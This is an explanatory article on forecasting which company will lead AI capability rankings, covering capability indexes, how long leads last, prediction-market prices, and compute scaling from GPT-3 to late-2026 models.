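# Forecasting which AI developer leads and when: trend extrapolation and contingency

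## What it means to forecast the leading AI developer

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Most of it concerns the technology as a whole, but some forecasters try to predict which company will lead at a later date. The developers competing for first place in published rankings of large language models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

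Forecasting the leading AI developer involves two questions. The first is when the frontier, the highest capability any AI model has reached by a given date on a stated measure, will get to a certain level. The second is which company will then be the leading developer, meaning its model holds the top score on that measure. A forecaster can be right about the level and wrong about the company, so it makes sense to grade the two forecasts separately.

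Forecasters can approach the question in two broad ways. They can use trend extrapolation, which extends a measured growth rate in computing power, cost or capability. Or they can look for contingency, the degree to which an outcome would have differed had a particular person, decision or organisation been different. Either way, they have to say which measure of leadership they are using, and that choice alone can change which developer leads.

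### Three yardsticks

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses many benchmarks into one capability score per model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and any single one wears out. Early models score close to zero on it, later ones close to full marks, and at both ends the test hardly separates a good model from a better one. Epoch gets round this by fitting all models and all benchmarks together. Each model has a capability number, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

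expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so the fit can recover which tests are hard, and good results on hard tests lift a model most. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way, and requires at least four results before it scores a model. The units are arbitrary: Epoch pinned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. For a sense of scale, when Epoch launched the index a gain of five points went roughly with a doubling of METR's time horizon. (METR is an evaluation organisation, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.)

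Because ECI scores are fitted jointly, a new benchmark result can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested, so no score is final. In July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch's scores as 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above both. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September, Sol had dropped to last of the three, with 161.1 to Fable 5's 162.5 and Opus 5's 161.6. Anyone who cites an ECI lead of a point or two should therefore give the date of the edition.

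Arena, formerly LMArena or Chatbot Arena, ranks models by user votes. A user types a request and picks the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model much like the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into a ranking. Arena therefore measures which answers people prefer on their own requests, without an answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that in the rankings of 7 July 2026, Fable 5 led for text and OpenAI came tenth. Yet in Epoch's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, is within a point of Fable 5. Epoch leaves vote-based ratings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

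The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark results. The firm that publishes it, Artificial Analysis, chooses the benchmarks and their weights. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test of multi-week office projects with thousands of source files and another on 4,592 pages of professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had saturated. It also doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

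Such revisions can erase a lead. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish news channel TRT Haber, followed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through three versions of the index in about a week of September 2026. Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then the two tied at 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the tie on 9 September and added that Astra reached the same score at about 40% of the cost per task. The firm has since released version 5.0, for which it lists nine evaluations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put the newer Fable 5.2 at the top with 65. That is one point less than its predecessor scored on version 4.1.1, but the two scores can't be compared because they come from different versions of the index.

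The late-July rankings that The Decoder reported show that the leading developer can depend on which index a forecast uses. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, which put Anthropic first. ECI ranked Sol first at the same time, which put OpenAI ahead. Neither ranking was wrong, because the indexes used different tests and weighted them differently, and only a point or two separated models that are good at different things. The way evaluators score refusals can also decide a model's rank. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Fable 5 declined some test prompts. It stayed at or near the top when evaluators let an older Anthropic model answer in its place, but its standing dropped significantly when others counted each refusal as a failure.

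### Measuring a lead

A lead in index points is the leader's best score minus the best score of any other company. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, that is 162.5 for Fable 5 minus 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, or 0.8 points. Dividing that lead by the frontier's monthly growth converts it to months. Epoch put that growth at about 15 points a year after April 2024, or 1.25 a month. Its September figure is 14 a year, or 1.17 a month. At either rate, Anthropic's lead is about three weeks. Epoch's 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a lead of that size is indistinguishable from a tie.

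How many months a lead in points represents depends on how fast scores are rising at the time. Epoch found a rate of only 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", the practice of working through many intermediate steps before answering. At that rate, a three-point lead equals six months, compared with about two and a half months at 14 points a year.

One can also measure a lead by waiting for a rival to catch up and counting the days. Epoch AI used this method and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 for a little over three months from December 2024. The two methods can give different answers. When it was released, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. At 14 points a year, that is more than six months of progress, but Google passed o1 in half that time. A company that is catching up can move faster than the frontier,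 especially when the leader has just shown that a technique works.

### From spending to capability

Behind a trend forecast there is usually a chain of four links, each with its own growth rate.

The size of a developer's largest training run depends on how much it spends to buy or rent chips, how much computing power each dollar provides, and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run of each future year from these three quantities.

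Chips then yield training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Epoch AI gives a small example: 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, running for two months at 30% of that speed. Multiplied out, this comes to roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The same total can be reckoned from the model's side with a standard approximation:

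C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The run in the example could train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 2.6 trillion tokens. The formula fits less well when the model learns from its own attempts at a task, since generating those attempts also takes computation.

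The next factor is compute efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Training compute multiplied by efficiency is effective compute, so a company with half its rival's chips and twice its efficiency has the same effective compute. Efficiency is much harder to observe than a chip order, and estimates of how much it differs between developers are contested. Research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces their successors, would mainly affect efficiency.

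The last link runs from effective compute to capability, which rises roughly with the logarithm:

score = a + b × log10(C × efficiency)

Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points, b, to the index. If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, the index rises in a straight line, which is why forecasters can extrapolate it linearly.

The current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the institute updated on 5 November 2026.

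| Link | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (since 2023) |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× (since 2020) |
| Compute efficiency | no headline rate |
| Frontier on ECI | +14 points (since September 2024) |

Multiplying spending growth (3.5) by price-performance growth (1.49) gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and longer training runs have also contributed to compute growth.

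The fivefold growth in training compute is an average since 2020, but the index sped up partway through that period. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If compute growth was steady throughout, the acceleration came from efficiency or from a change in b, and a forecast based only on compute would have missed it.

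### A worked example: GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it has 150 points by definition. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, which is 392 days or 1.07 years later. At 15 points a year the frontier should by then have stood at

150 + 15 × 1.07 = 166.1

Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model 167.

This flatters the method a little, because Epoch measured the rate of 15 on data that ran past GPT-5's release. A stricter test uses only the six reasoning models that set records up to and including GPT-5. A straight line through their scores in Epoch's September table also climbs 14 points a year, and reaches about 165.4 on the day of Astra's release. Epoch's own line, fitted to all the record-holders up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for that day, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra therefore arrived some six weeks ahead of schedule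 and well inside the range. (All of these scores come from 2026 editions of the index; a forecaster working in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.)

The forecast depended on picking the right trend line. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, extended to the same day, gives only about 145. The error would have been 22 points, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. Extrapolation from August 2025 worked because the break in the trend had already happened.

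The calculation contains no information about which company would lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held the record at some point between the two models, and their scores all lie close to the same line. The arithmetic would be the same if Google had built the model that scored 167. The simplest rule for naming a leader, that whoever leads now will lead next, is not reliable either. Applied in August 2025, it correctly gives OpenAI, but applied to Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, two days before Astra, it wrongly gives Anthropic.

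A forecast could instead use separate trends for each company. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If training compute follows spending, Anthropic's grows by a factor of 4/3 relative to OpenAI's each year, which is an eighth of a tenfold increase on a log scale. A tenfold increase adds at most about 20 points on ECI, even if efficiency contributes nothing (the annual gain of 14 points divided by the 0.7 of a tenfold step that training compute takes each year). The difference in spending therefore adds at most 2.5 points a year, or two months of progress. This advantage matters if it lasts for several years, but over a single year, differences in when the companies finish their models can easily outweigh it.

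### Contingency

A claim that an outcome was contingent is a claim about what would have happened under a different history, so it needs an explicit test. The test is to replace one element of the actual history with a plausible alternative, keep the rest fixed, and estimate how much the outcome changes. The alternative should be one that could realistically have happened, such as a company being led by the person who would probably otherwise have been chief executive, or its board choosing the option it nearly chose.

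The contingent element can be a person, a decision or an organisation's way of working, and a single event often involves all three. One example is xAI's Colossus data center, which the company needed to train its model Grok 3. Epoch reports that xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business and then chose to acquire the chips itself. That decision could realistically have gone the other way. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, where one to two years is usual. If the company could repeat that speed on other projects and under other managers, the speed is part of how xAI works. If it depended on one person who could override everyone else, it is contingent on that person, and xAI would lose it when they left. The distinction matters because an organisation's way of working tends to persist, so forecasters can observe it this year and project it into the next, but they usually learn of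 a single decision only after someone has made it.

This is consistent with trend extrapolation, because a compute trend is itself the sum of what companies and their investors decide. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending, which people can stop, and less of it to better hardware. Epoch's 2025 projection puts the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 at $200 billion if past growth continues, $30 billion if disappointing progress makes investors hold back, and $1 trillion if they come to expect widespread automation. Epoch also predicted a slowdown in its essay on lead times, arguing that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns, and that cautious investors will wait for the returns.

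The frontier is the highest score any company has reached, so its trend is steadier than the company decisions behind it. When several companies are close together, losing any one of them lowers the frontier only slightly. For example, removing Anthropic from Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, with everything else unchanged, lowers the top score from 162.5 to 161.7, or about three weeks of progress, but makes OpenAI the leading developer.

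In the same exercise for December 2024, removing OpenAI and all its models lowers the top score from 142.7 to 135.2. That gap represents months of progress rather than weeks, because OpenAI had a new method that the other companies did not yet have. Both calculations ignore how the rest of the industry would have reacted. Without OpenAI, its staff and capital would have gone to other laboratories, which might soon have found the method themselves. But those laboratories had o1 to learn from in early 2025, and without it they might have taken longer than they did.

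## Who has led since GPT-4, and what betting markets expected

GPT-4 led ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026 and found that the median one led for about seven weeks. The longest leads among them were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

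In Epoch's count, a model takes the lead when it scores higher than every earlier model, and keeps it until a later model outscores it. Any margin is enough, even one far inside the models' confidence intervals. Epoch notes that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it had required a statistically significant difference. Epoch uses today's scores throughout, so the count shows who led in hindsight, which may differ from what people believed at the time.

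GPT-4's lead lasted so long partly because its rivals were far behind. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, no other company's model from 2023 comes within five points of GPT-4, and at the growth rate of that period, scores took about ten months to rise five points. But OpenAI also took more than a year to beat its own model, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Had it released something stronger in the autumn of 2023, GPT-4's time at the top would have been about half as long, but OpenAI would have led for just as many days. The seven-week median therefore shows how quickly models go out of date, and finding out which company led takes a separate count.

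### The record by company

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". Epoch's September data also contain 17 changes, but eight of them replaced one OpenAI model with another. Merging consecutive models from the same company leaves ten periods, each led by one company, between the release of GPT-4 and that of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

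| Company | Took the lead | Lost the lead | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 194 | 2 |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | 4 |
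| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | 86 | 1 |

OpenAI led on 1,014 of these 1,269 days, or 80%. Anthropic led on 210 days and Google on 45, and no other company led at all. Leaving out GPT-4's first year lowers OpenAI's share to 72%. The median period after GPT-4's is 84 days, so a company typically kept the lead for twelve weeks, compared with seven for a single model. (Epoch's September table dates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, while the 98 days it gives for o1 imply 25 March. The later date would add six days to OpenAI's total.)

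Some of the periods depend on very small margins. ProPakistani reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch listed it ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A few weeks later, on 8 July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding about GPT-4's long lead. In the scores behind that finding, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. In September Fable 5 was ahead again. If the July order is right, Fable 5's 86 days in the lead count for OpenAI, whose share rises to 87%. Claude 3 Opus had an even smaller margin over GPT-4, 0.3 points. If taking the lead required beating the record by at least one point, Anthropic would lose both periods and OpenAI's share would be 90%.

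OpenAI would have led on exactly the same days without its "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer and set five of its records. Its lead would sometimes have been narrow, though. The ordinary GPT-5.2 is only a quarter of a point above the Google model it would have had to beat.

A more serious gap is that the record covers only models with a score. Epoch's table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners were using by April 2026, but gives no score for it, so the count could miss an Anthropic lead that spring.

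Extending the count to 17 November 2026 adds 75 days, too few for the newest releases to change the overall picture much. OpenAI's share of the whole period is 81% if GPT-6 Astra or another OpenAI model led throughout those days, and 75% if a rival overtook Astra immediately and stayed ahead.

The table can also be used to test the rule that the current leader will still lead 90 days later. This rule is right on 67% of the days for which the outcome is known, while always predicting OpenAI is right on 78%. The current-leader rule does worse because it stops predicting OpenAI whenever a rival takes the lead, and those leads were short. Anthropic or Google led on 169 of the days tested, and the same company led 90 days later on only 18 of them.

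Nobody in 2023 knew that OpenAI would be the right company to name for three and a half years. But the comparison suggests that forecasters should give more weight to a company's results over several releases than to who released a model most recently.

### Why the top score is easier to predict than its holder

Suppose four equally strong companies release a model on the same day, and each score equals the trend plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score will on average be about 1.5 points above the trend, with a standard deviation of only about 1 point, which is less than a month of progress. A forecaster can therefore predict the top score quite accurately, but has only a 25% chance of naming the company that gets it.

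In reality companies release models at different times, and the later one benefits from the trend. If the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month, a model released t months after the current leader is expected to score 1.25 × t points more. Both scores have a random error of 1.5 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.12. The chance that the new model takes the lead is

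probability = Φ(1.25 × t / 2.12)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. After one month the chance is 72%, and after two months it is 88%. With equally strong companies, then, the best guess for the leader at any moment is whoever released last, and a forecaster who wants to name the leader three months ahead mostly has to predict release dates.

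A company with a lasting advantage changes this. If the leader's company is usually a points better than the challenger's, the formula becomes

probability = Φ((1.25 × t − a) / 2.12)

| Months since the leader's release | No advantage | Leader's company 2 points better | Leader's company 4 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 59% | 24% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% | 45% |

A challenger four points behind has to wait more than three months before it has an even chance of leading. If the stronger company releases a new model every two months, the challenger will hardly ever lead.

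The error of 1.5 points is an assumption, but it is reasonable because the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 scatter around Epoch's trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The formula also assumes the leader is an average model, but it probably took the lead by doing better than expected. For example, o1 was 1.6 points above the line. If the leader is known to be 1.5 points above the trend, a new model from an equally strong company has only a 43% chance of beating it after one month and a 75% chance after two.

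Epoch's scores provide a check on which column fits. Between February 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic beat its own best score eight times, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Those eight models came out between six and 69 days after the model that then held the overall record. If Anthropic had been as strong as the leader each time, about six of them should have taken the lead, but none did. On average they scored 3.9 points below Epoch's trend line, which put them about three months behind. OpenAI beat its own best score ten times from September 2024 to April 2026. Those ten models were on the trend line on average, and each one also set the overall record.

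If Anthropic is four points behind, the formula gives it about one success in eight attempts and a 23% chance of none. The record fits a lasting OpenAI advantage much better than equally strong companies taking turns in the lead. The four-point gap comes from the same scores, so this isn't an independent test, but the companies clearly weren't equally strong in that period.

The advantage then disappeared in a single release. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was 3.8 points below the line, and Fable 5, released twelve days later, was half a point above it. Anyone who had projected Anthropic's average shortfall forward would have wrongly predicted that OpenAI would lead in the summer of 2026. A company's advantage is useful for forecasting while it lasts, but eight consecutive shortfalls did not show when it would end.

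### How the betting markets define the leader

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 79 cents can be read as a probability of about 79%. Both run markets on which model will rank first on Arena, the leaderboard built from users' votes.

Polymarket traders bet on a company, while Kalshi traders bet on a named model, according to DeFi Rate, a website that covers these markets. In the markets for the end of November 2026, a Polymarket bet on Anthropic would win if any eligible Anthropic model came first, but a Kalshi bet on Claude Opus 5.5 would lose if a different Claude model did. The Kalshi price for one model is therefore a lower bound on the chance that its company wins, and a trader who expects a company to win with a model it hasn't announced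 yet may have nothing to buy on Kalshi.

Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, so if a new model takes first place between those times, the platforms can name different winners on the same day.

Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* reproduces the rules of Polymarket's market for the end of March 2026. The winner was the company whose model had the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 March, with "style control" switched off. Style control statistically corrects scores for the length and formatting of answers, because voters tend to prefer long and neatly formatted ones. Ties were broken alphabetically by company name, which favored Anthropic, then Google, OpenAI and xAI, in that order.

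A second market, whose rules appear in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of March?*, used the same leaderboard at the same minute but with style control on. The two markets could therefore be settled correctly with different winners for "the best AI model" on the same day.

### What traders expected for March 2026

Polymarket opened *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) on 2 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A copy of the page from January 2026 showed Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%.

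On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. It scored five points higher on ECI than the company's previous best, Anthropic's largest step since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of February* shows that Polymarket's February market paid out on Anthropic. Average purchase prices for Anthropic among the positions on that page ranged from 4.4 to 98.4 cents, which shows how far opinion had moved.

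PolyPulse's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of March* reports that Anthropic's price in the end-of-March market had reached 89.1% by 13 March. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model at the end of March* gives a later price of 98 cents in the version of the market with style control.

These prices predate the check, so they don't prove the result, but Anthropic almost certainly won. According to Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, a version of Opus 4.6 was first on Arena on 13 June. If another company led on 31 March, it must have passed Anthropic after February and then fallen behind the same model again by June.

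One can grade the January forecast with the Brier score. For each company, take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the winner, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong company scores 2. If Anthropic won, the January prices score

0.79² + 0.103² + 0.055² + (1 − 0.036)² = 1.57

Someone who knew only the names of the four companies could have given each a 25% chance and scored 0.75. The market's forecast in January did about twice as badly.

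Prices closer to the check were much more accurate. Struct also shows that in late May traders gave Anthropic a 99% chance of leading at the end of that month and a 76% chance at the end of June, and that the June figure had risen to 92% by mid-June. Anthropic probably won both markets, since Opus 4.6 was first on 13 June and Fable 5 was first on 7 July. Because only Anthropic's price is known, we can calculate only an upper limit on the score, which assumes that traders put all the remaining probability on one rival.

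| Date of the price | Check | Anthropic's price | Brier score if Anthropic won |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 31 March | 3.6% | 1.57 |
| 13 March | 31 March | 89.1% | at most 0.02 |
| Late May | 30 June | 76% | at most 0.12 |
| Mid-June | 30 June | 92% | at most 0.01 |
| Late May | 31 May | 99% | close to 0 |

The good scores in this table were easier to get because two weeks before a check, traders can see the leaderboard and most of the models that will be on it. In January they had to predict a model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. The same price also means something different depending on how much time is left. At 89% with 18 days left, traders are mostly judging that no new model will arrive in time, while at 79% two or three months ahead, they are predicting how the next round of models will turn out.

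In the example with four companies releasing on the same day, a company needs a lasting advantage of about 2.8 ECI points over the other three to have a 79% chance of finishing first. That is more than two months of progress. The market used Arena instead of ECI, so this is only a rough guide to the lead its forecast implied. Traders may also have expected some rivals to release nothing before April, in which case Google could have won with a smaller advantage. But a company that had released the latest strong model was not obviously that far ahead, and OpenAI had already overtaken Google on ECI on 11 December.

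The January prices were based on very little trading. The copy shows about $254,000 traded in total, including about $28,000 on Google. By 13 March traders had put $844,000 into the Anthropic contract alone. In a small market, a few people can set the price, and those who disagree have little to gain from correcting it when their money would be tied up for months.

One bad forecast also can't show that the market is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often things happen. Events with a probability of 3.6% should occur about once in 28 times. Testing calibration would require collecting many markets, recording each one's price the same length of time before its check, and comparing the prices with the results. Even a dozen monthly markets would provide less evidence than a dozen independent events, because the same company often wins several in a row. Anthropic's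 wins in the first half of 2026 largely reflect one event, the success of Opus 4.6 with Arena's voters.

### The level forecast for the same date

A forecaster in January 2026 could also have predicted roughly what the top ECI score would be on 31 March. By January, nine reasoning models had set ECI records, from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 13.1 points a year and reaches 158.2 on 31 March. The best model on that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6, so the forecast was about 0.4 points too low, or ten days of progress at that rate.

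The error was this small partly by luck, since record-setting models typically miss the trend line by about a point. But an error three times as large would still have equaled only a month of progress. Traders forecasting the leader on the same date gave a 3.6% chance to the company that went on to lead.

The two forecasts were about different measures, which had different leaders. Traders had favoured Google and given OpenAI a 5.5% chance. Arena's voters put Anthropic first, while OpenAI led on ECI, which is based on benchmarks, on 31 March. In Epoch's September scores, Opus 4.6 never led. It was 0.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which had been out since December, and 1.2 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on the same day as Opus 4.6.

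OpenAI's 80% share therefore applies only to ECI. Anthropic ranked first on Arena at the end of February 2026, almost certainly at the end of March, and again in June. OpenAI led on ECI on the February and March dates. Anthropic also took the lead earlier on the Artificial Analysis index than on ECI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place on the index with 64.9 points and that Anthropic held the top two spots. Opus 4.8 was second, so Anthropic had already been ahead of OpenAI on that index before Fable 5, while OpenAI still led on ECI.

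Part of this disagreement comes from which versions of a model an evaluator includes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5, the best model there from any other company, by about five points. On ECI, it led GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points but GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one. (The two indexes use different scales, so the sizes of the leads can't be compared directly.) The comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro is more useful for judging whether OpenAI could build a model as good as Fable 5, while the comparison with GPT-5.5 is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use at an ordinary price.

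### First place in November 2026

By November 2026 each of the three yardsticks had a different company in front, going by the latest standing available for each.

| Yardstick | Leading model | Company | Standing as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | GPT-6 Astra (167) | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Anthropic | November 2026 |
| Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November 2026 |

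The Arena entry is based on DeFi Rate's account of the betting markets, which treats Gemini 4 Carbon as the strongest contender on the text leaderboard. DeFi Rate also warns that other models' good coding results don't decide the market, which depends only on the text ranking.

OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company claims new records on several individual tests. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, it reports that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points for 5% of the cost. By the same account, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much. On a test of legal work, it reports more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate at about a sixth of the cost. It also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists, citing one test of scientific work on the command line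 and another that uses real biological data.

These are a developer's own claims about tests it chose to present, and the scores compared on Agents' Last Exam did not cover quite the same tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers 113. The leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model stood in for Fable. Those tasks are 7% of the test, so counting them differently could shift the gap by a few points in either direction. The large difference in cost is harder to explain away and matters to buyers, but none of the three yardsticks takes cost into account.

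A model can also lead an index without leading every test in it. Fable 5 came first overall in the Artificial Analysis index in June, despite setting records on only five of its ten evaluations, because the index averages all ten.

Epoch's trend gives a rough estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of setting a new ECI record. The trend line reaches 168.2 on 17 November, 1.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's score. With a random error of 1.5 points, an on-trend model released that day would have about a 79% chance of setting a record. The same estimate applies to a release from any company keeping up with the frontier, so it is better evidence that the record will soon fall than of who will break it.

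Epoch's trend line reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for the next record-setting model. GPT-6 Astra has already passed the bottom of that interval, so a new record will have to be above 167. Kalshi and Polymarket will both check Arena on 31 December too. At Epoch's rate, the frontier gains a little over one point a month. In the September data, four companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic (Google, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI) were between 5.2 and 6.3 points behind the leader, Fable 5.

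## OpenAI's early bet on scale and GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, on 28 May 2020. Like OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, it had learned to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. OpenAI had kept much the same design and made it 117 times larger. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training.

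Google looked better placed than OpenAI to build such a model. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind both GPT models. It also designed its own AI chips, owned the research company DeepMind and had far more money. Two OpenAI publications from before May 2020 show how much of GPT-3 a forecaster could have predicted, and whether anything in them suggested that OpenAI would build it.

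### What forecasters could have extrapolated

The first is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which plotted the training compute of well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years, since the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It also warned that past growth could not be used to predict when the trend would end.

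Extending that line to May 2020 would have overestimated GPT-3's training compute about 190-fold. At a doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have grown about 370-fold from the end of 2017. But Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), puts GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.)

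GPT-3 was a very large training run for a language model, but DeepMind had already used half as much compute on a board game. OpenAI had also trained OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, for which Epoch AI lists 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3's total. OpenAI's new decision with GPT-3 was to use this much compute on predicting text.

The second publication gave a reason to do that. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss depends on its size, its data and its compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, here in units called nats per token, and lower is better. When compute was the only limit, the results followed a power law:

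loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, spent as efficiently as possible. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The formula is useful for forecasting because the gains, though small, are regular.

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so predicting GPT-3's loss required a long extrapolation. If OpenAI used all of GPT-3's compute efficiently, the formula predicts a loss of 1.76. Branwen gets 1.73 from the curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models. The two studies used different text, so the comparison isn't exact, but the law clearly did not fail at GPT-3's scale.

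Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. For GPT-3's compute budget, their formula gives roughly 340 billion tokens. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 300 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

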